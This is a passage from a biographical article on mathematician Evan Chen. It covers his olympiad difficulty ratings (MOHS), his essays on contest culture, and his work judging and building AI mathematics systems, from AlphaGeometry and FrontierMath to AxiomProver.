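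Chen has also written shorter free texts. *The OTIS Excerpts* contains 202 problems with solutions, mostly for beginners, on inequalities, functional equations, combinatorics and number theory. It leaves out geometry because he already has a book on that. His site also offers a book for 18.02, MIT's multivariable calculus course, which has 400 to 500 students at a time. Chen led one of the course's small review sections in his last semester and found that it covered more ground in less depth than his other teaching.

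### The MOHS scale

In November 2019, Chen published difficulty ratings for many past olympiad problems as the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), a pun on the Mohs scale for minerals. In *MOHS hardness scale*, Chen (2019) hoped that the ratings would help students choose practice problems and that coaches would find his reasoning useful. He had held them back for months because he feared they might do more harm than good, for example by disappointing a student who had just solved their first IMO problem and then saw that he had rated it 0.

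The ratings go up in steps of 5, written 5M, 10M and so on. They refer to the layout of the IMO, which has three problems on each of two days. Problems 1 and 4 are normally the easiest, and 3 and 6 the hardest. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, defines the levels as follows:

| Rating | Meaning | Example from the IMO |
|---|---|---|
| 0M | Too easy for the IMO | |
| 5M | Very easy, but acceptable | 2019, problem 1: an equation for an unknown function |
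| 10M | Easy for most contestants | 2018, problem 1: two parallel lines |
| 15M | Comfortable for students from the top ten countries | 2018, problem 4: a game with stones on a grid |
| 20M | Probably too hard for problem 1 or 4 | 2018, problem 5: a sum of fractions |
| 25M | Medium; may trouble members of top teams | 2019, problem 2: four points on a circle |
| 30M | Slightly harder than a typical problem 2 or 5 | 2018, problem 2: a repeating sequence |
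| 35M | The hardest that should appear as problem 2 or 5 | 2024, problem 5: Turbo the snail |
| 40M | Hard; no country should get full marks | 2017, problem 3: a hunter and an invisible rabbit |
| 45M | Usually solved by only a handful of contestants | 2018, problem 6: two angles that add up to 180° |
| 50M | Brutal; solved by fewer than about five | 2007, problem 6: planes covering all but one point of a grid |
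| 55M–60M | Unsuitable for a timed exam | |

Chen rates problems for well-trained students. If a problem is straightforward with projective geometry but hard without it, he suggests a rating of 15M. He now puts barycentric coordinates at 10M, which shows how common the technique has become since he had to reconstruct it himself. He also counts tedious details toward a problem's difficulty, because he thinks contestants should write complete solutions.

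Chen uses contest statistics but sometimes overrides them. In 2017, contestants averaged 2.304 points on problem 2 and only 0.042 on problem 3, yet he rates both 40M. He thinks the marking scheme for problem 2 was far too generous, and many students earned 4 or 5 points without solving it. The problem also took up so much time that few seriously tried problem 3. Chen solved problem 3 without paper in a shopping mall, and many students have solved it when he gave it to them separately. He admits that this evidence is anecdotal.

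In another case, he solved the first problem of 2005 immediately but rated it 20M after seeing in the statistics that students from many top countries had missed it. These choices are reasonable, but another expert could choose differently, and Chen stresses that the ratings are only his opinion. He recommends looking at them after trying a problem, since students who avoid everything rated 40M or higher will never learn to solve such problems.

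In *MOHS was a mistake*, published in January 2024, Chen (2024) says that the scale had helped beginners and coaches, as he intended, but had also encouraged endless heated arguments over whether a problem deserved 10 or 30. Students who miss an "easy" problem may doubt that they are good problem solvers, and people who call a problem easy may be accused of elitism. Students also confidently predicted how many people had solved a problem, and were often badly wrong.

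He suspects their egos cause most of this trouble, although he notes that judging a problem properly also takes time. He now tells students who no longer need help choosing practice problems not to use the scale, because they would learn more by asking which step was hardest and why. But he has not withdrawn the ratings. The 2025 version includes the 2024 IMO, held six months after he called the scale a mistake. The research group Epoch AI has also used MOHS ratings in its work on AI.

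### When contests stop being a game

That April, Chen connected the same anxiety to a wider change among ambitious students. In *The infinitely many stages of grief*, Chen (2024) argues that these students no longer feel free to work on what interests them and instead pursue whatever seems most prestigious. He had enjoyed his own first TSTST even though he solved nothing, but when he visited the exam room in 2023, it felt to him like a funeral. Students and staff had suggested removing the test from MOP, but he thought this would treat only a symptom.

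Adults often try to help by telling students that contests are not real mathematics. Chen had objected to this message eight years earlier, because people use "math" for several activities, including contest training, university study and research. He argued that researchers had claimed the word for their own work and then judged contests by how relevant they were to that work. He also warned that replacing olympiads with research as the measure of success would only make people more egotistic.

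By 2024 he believed this had happened. He compares the message to telling a person with anorexia that their bathroom scale is inaccurate, only for them to buy a more precise one. He would be glad to see many teenagers excited about long research projects, but he doubts that excitement explains the growing demand for high-school research. He bases this on the students he meets, many of whom are among the country's most successful contestants, and says he would love to be wrong. Students who still treat contests as a hobby are less likely to reach MOP, so he may see fewer of them.

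## How he came to judge AI mathematics

In January 2024, Chen commented publicly on an AI system that solved olympiad problems. By the end of that year he had co-authored a test of AI mathematics. He now consults for Axiom Math, whose AI system proves theorems. The first clear record of that job dates from May 2026, at least nine months after his comments on other companies' systems.

### AlphaGeometry

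The system he commented on was AlphaGeometry, which Google's AI laboratory DeepMind built to prove theorems in plane geometry. Its symbolic deduction engine applies fixed rules to the given facts until it reaches the conclusion or can deduce nothing new. If it gets stuck, a language model adds a point to the diagram and the engine tries again. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example, proving that a triangle with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. The model adds D, the midpoint of BC. The line AD then splits the triangle into two triangles with the same three side lengths, so the angles at B and C are equal.

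The engine lists everything its rules can deduce from the given facts, so it can find hidden circles like the two in the quadrilateral problem from Chen's textbook. It also writes equalities between angles, ratios and lengths as equations of the form a − b = c − d and solves them together. For instance, it derives b = d from a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, because 2b and 2d both equal a + c. But it can't add a point that the problem doesn't mention.

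The language model learned to add points without seeing any human proofs. The researchers generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, had the engine deduce what it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it needed. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs. About 9 million of the proofs needed an extra point, and the model learned from these which points are worth adding.

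AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 geometry problems from the IMO since 2000. The best earlier program solved 10, and *AlphaGeometry* (Trinh and Luong, 2024) gives 25.9 as the average for gold medalists. The deduction engine solved 14 on its own, and 18 with human-written rules for adding points. These figures support Chen's view that the main breakthrough was combining a neural network with a deduction system. The comparison with medalists is rough, though, because the researchers had to translate each problem into a special geometry language, which could express only about three quarters of the IMO's non-combinatorial geometry problems.

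Chen evaluated a selection of AlphaGeometry's solutions for DeepMind. Trinh and colleagues also sent its solutions from 2000 and 2015, years in which it solved both geometry problems, to an unnamed coach of the US team who had written books on olympiad geometry. The coach, who was probably Chen, recommended full marks.

In the comment that DeepMind published, Chen called the output "both verifiable and clean". By verifiable he meant that a computer could check every step, whereas earlier AI solutions to proof problems were right only some of the time and needed a person to check them. By clean he meant that people could read it. AlphaGeometry used angles and similar triangles, as students do, when a program could have turned each problem into coordinates and produced pages of algebra. Chen told his blog's readers that the methods came from the first few chapters of his geometry book and that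 they could check the proofs by hand. Checking could take a while, since the solution to problem 3 of 2015 has 109 steps. Trinh and colleagues also acknowledged that AlphaGeometry's proofs are harder to read because it works with more basic tools than people do.

### FrontierMath and the case for short answers

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. Chen is listed fifth of 24 authors on its technical paper. In his blog post *FrontierMath* (2024), he writes that the organizers he watched were "pretty ruthless" about rejecting problems with guessable answers. He stresses that the opinions are his own, and he doesn't say whether he wrote or reviewed any of the problems.

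His argument starts from what contest organizers usually want. FrontierMath keeps their demand for insight but reverses the other two:

| | IMO and Putnam | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|
| Insight | A new idea, not just standard techniques | The same |
| Computation | Light enough for pencil and paper | Heavy, since the solver has a computer |
| Knowledge | High-school or undergraduate mathematics | Specialist theory, since the solver can look things up |
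| What the solver submits | Usually a proof | A short answer |

Contests require proofs because graders can usually learn very little from a bare answer. Many IMO problems have no final answer to find, and when there is one, it is typically easy to guess and hard to prove. For example, the answer to the problem about Turbo the snail is 3, but a contestant who only guesses it has shown almost nothing.

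Solvers who have a computer can be asked to write an algorithm instead of a proof. Chen compares FrontierMath to two places where this happens, the International Olympiad in Informatics, which is a programming contest, and Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve with code. The answers to such problems can be so large or complicated that a solver is very unlikely to find them without the right idea. The OTIS application problem about p² + q³ is a small example. Chen concedes that short answers are not a perfect replacement for proofs.

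Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024), who announced the benchmark for Epoch AI, aimed to keep the chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics below 1%. None of the six leading models they tested solved more than 2% of the problems. In the current version, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run Python code while it works and use up to a million tokens, the small pieces of text it reads and writes. It then submits a short program that returns its answer.

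Chen's post didn't mention OpenAI, which had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to reveal this and received it only after the launch. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could see all the problems and all but 50 of the solutions, which Epoch AI was holding back for independent tests. Many contributors had not known about the arrangement, and Epoch AI admitted that it should have told them more. It didn't name those contributors, so its explanation doesn't show whether Chen knew.

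The answers caused more trouble. At the launch, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated from a second review that about one problem in 20 had an error. On May 11, 2026, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the problems, the corrected version of June 12 fixed 135 and removed 12, together 42% of the set. That left 338 problems, including 43 in Tier 4, the hardest level.

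These errors expose a weakness in relying on short answers. A computer can compare a model's answer with the official one, but this doesn't check whether the official one is right. IMO coordinators, who read hundreds of attempts at each problem, would probably notice a wrong official answer, but far fewer people see a problem that has to stay secret. Earlier FrontierMath scores therefore warrant some caution, since a model could lose the point for a right answer to a faulty problem.

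By October 2025, AI systems had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model had scored 98% on the corrected Tier 4, which has so few problems that this means a single miss. Later that month, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, for the Chinese outlet QbitAI, that GPT-6 Astra had solved the last Tier 4 problem that no model had solved.

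Epoch AI had already begun moving to unsolved problems. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Burnham (2026) introduced 68 questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all still open that August. An AI system must answer each with a complete proof or disproof in Lean. This restores the proof requirement that Chen had explained how to avoid, but a computer now does the grading.

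### Student problems as a benchmark

Epoch AI has also tested models on problems by Chen's students. Each year OTIS students write the problems for a mock version of the AIME, and Chen selects and edits them. Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* uses 45 of these problems, 15 from the 2024 exam and 30 from the two 2025 exams. Epoch AI considers them easier than FrontierMath but harder than the top level of MATH, an older benchmark.

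One of the problems, by Andy Liu, begins with 2,025 green pencils on a table. Every minute, one person removes two pencils at random and another adds a pink one. After 2,023 minutes two pencils remain, and the task is to find the probability that at least one is green.

The last pencil added is pink, so at most one green pencil can remain. A particular green pencil survives with probability

2023/2025 × 2022/2024 × … × 1/3 = 1/(1012 × 2025).

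At most one green pencil can survive, so adding this probability 2,025 times gives 1/1012. The exam answer is the last three digits of the numerator plus the denominator, which are 013.

In *OTIS Mock AIME 2025 Report*, Chen (2025) recalls that some editors found the previous year's exam "too clean" because many problems needed only one or two ideas and little calculation. He estimates that it was also about two and a half problems harder than a typical AIME. Partly to address this, he ran two exams in 2025 and designed the second to be closer to a real AIME. A model's score on Epoch AI's set is therefore not an estimate of its AIME score. Chen also published the problems with full solutions, so later models may have seen them in training, which FrontierMath's secrecy is meant to prevent.

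The next exam, which is not in Epoch AI's set, had an error like those in FrontierMath. OTIS announced in December 2025 that the numbers in problem 13 described an impossible quadrilateral, and Chen took the blame. Many students had submitted the intended answer anyway. Chen corrected the numbers and gave credit for either the original intended answer or the new one.

### The 2025 olympiad

In July 2025 Google and OpenAI announced that experimental language models had each solved five of the six IMO problems, just enough for a gold medal. In *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), Epoch AI used Chen's difficulty ratings to argue that the results revealed little about new abilities. Chen had rated the six problems 5M, 20M, 25M, 15M, 15M and 50M. Google's Deep Think had already solved a 30M problem from the USAMO, and its AlphaProof had solved a 40M problem at the 2024 IMO. The five solved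 problems were therefore easier than ones AI had solved before, and the sixth was harder than any AI had solved.

Chen's ratings, however, measure difficulty for people, not for models. None of the public models tested by the project MathArena could solve Problem 1, which he rated 5M. In it, n lines must cover a triangular arrangement of points. In his solution, Chen observes that if n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle, so removing it leaves a smaller triangle to work with. The experimental models needed paragraphs of algebra for this step. Problem 3, the hardest of the five by his ratings, was the only one that any public model solved consistently.

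The ratings alone are therefore weak evidence of what a model will find hard. But Epoch AI also read the models' proofs and found only abilities that earlier systems had already shown. It did judge the models more reliable, because each had only one attempt per problem and their five proofs had no logical gaps.

Chen had made a similar point a week earlier, on July 29, when he wrote that he was not an AI expert but was generally impressed by how far language models had come since 2024. The 2025 models worked in ordinary language, while AlphaProof's 2024 result had relied on Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* describes how experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand.

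Chen thought medal comparisons were "more distracting than helpful" and told readers to look at the problems instead, saying they would find the first five surprisingly accessible. Forty-five contestants tied on 35 points, the score for five full solutions. He called Problem 6 "brutal" and regretted that there was no problem of intermediate difficulty to test the models.

Problem 6 asks for the fewest rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and column stays uncovered. It can be done with far fewer than 4,048 tiles, the obvious answer. Chen wrote that existing models could not even find the best arrangement, let alone prove that it was best, and that he would see how long this lasted.

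The gap between AI and the top human contestants at the IMO lasted one more year. In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced that their systems had scored 100% on that year's exam, as AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

### Work for Axiom Math

By June 15, 2026, Chen was listing "math consultant for Axiom Math" among his jobs. He works there with Ken Ono, his mentor from the summer of 2015, and says this has led to several papers. It is less clear when he started. On February 5, Chen (2026) joked on his microblog that the name of the company's system, AxiomProver, was "kind of an oxymoron", since an axiom is a statement accepted without proof, but this doesn't show that he was already working there. On May 19, Chen, Ono and Zhang (2026) all gave Axiom email addresses in *Reciprocals of Partition Polynomials*.

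The company has a large financial interest in such papers. It raised $200 million in March at a valuation of $1.6 billion, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). Ono told Physics Today that he owns shares in it. Chen already preferred proofs that a computer can check before he took the job, and in 2024 he praised AlphaGeometry for producing them. In June 2026 he wrote that he was more interested in making Lean practical than in feeding contest problems to language models for "medal-bragging on Twitter".

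*Fel's Conjecture on Syzygies of Numerical Semigroups* (2026) describes how AxiomProver works. People give it three files: a statement of the problem in ordinary mathematical language, a one-line instruction and the version of Lean to use. It returns one Lean file that states the problem and another that proves it. The human authors then write a paper for human readers, without using AI. They had chosen an open problem they thought was within reach of Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics, so the result is weak evidence of how AxiomProver would do on an arbitrary problem.

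Chen, Ono and Zhang gave AxiomProver a broader test with ten conjectures about partitions. A partition of n is a way to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring their order. For each partition, one multiplies together a factor 1 + xⁱ for every part i, and then adds up the reciprocals of these products. For n = 2 the partitions are 2 and 1 + 1, and the sum is

1/(1 + x²) + 1/(1 + x)² = (2x² + 2x + 2) / ((1 + x²)(1 + x)²).

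One conjecture predicts that the numerator and denominator of such a fraction share no factor once any factor common to all the terms is cancelled. To prove this, one checks that the numerator is never zero where the denominator is. For n = 2, the denominator is zero at −1, i and −i, where the numerator is 2, 2i and −2i.

For larger n, most terms of the numerator can vanish at such a point, and the rest reduce to the same problem for a smaller number. There, each factor 1 + xⁱ is a complex number whose angle is proportional to i. The parts of every partition have the same sum, so the remaining terms all have the same angle and cannot cancel.

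AxiomProver proved six of the ten conjectures without further mathematical help, and three remained open. Two of the six were already known to be equivalent, and another needed a correction to its printed formula.

The tenth conjecture, as printed, was that the square of each number in a certain list of coefficients is at least the product of its two neighbors. AxiomProver refuted it. For n = 4, the list is 4, 10, 18, 18, 20, 18, 18, 10, 4, and 18² = 324 is less than 18 × 20 = 360. The mathematicians who had proposed the conjecture replied that they had meant to exclude n = 4 and n = 5, and that version was still open.

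The conjectures had been public for only eight days, so they had not withstood years of effort. The proofs are elementary and build on earlier lemmas by the people who proposed the conjectures. But Chen and his colleagues reported the outcome of all ten tasks, which tells readers more about AxiomProver's limits than a single success would. They also explain that the Lean files could not serve as the paper because Lean code spells out every routine detail and uses whatever approach suits its library, so they had to work out the ideas behind the code before explaining them.

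Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement matches what they meant. The process can also improve a statement. *Parity of k-differentials in genus zero and one* (2026) concerns a conjecture by Quentin Gendron and Dawei Chen (not Evan Chen). AxiomProver marked one assumption of a lemma in the paper as unused, so its proof covered a slightly more general result than requested.

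Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. Axiom's own papers also began to give AxiomProver a larger role. For *Ternary polynomial relations and periods of cusp forms* (October 2026), it helped search the literature, run numerical experiments, and propose and reject strategies before the proofs took shape. The authors set the direction and took responsibility for the results. They also used a tool called Comparator to check the two main theorems against separately written definitions, which guards against proving the wrong statement.
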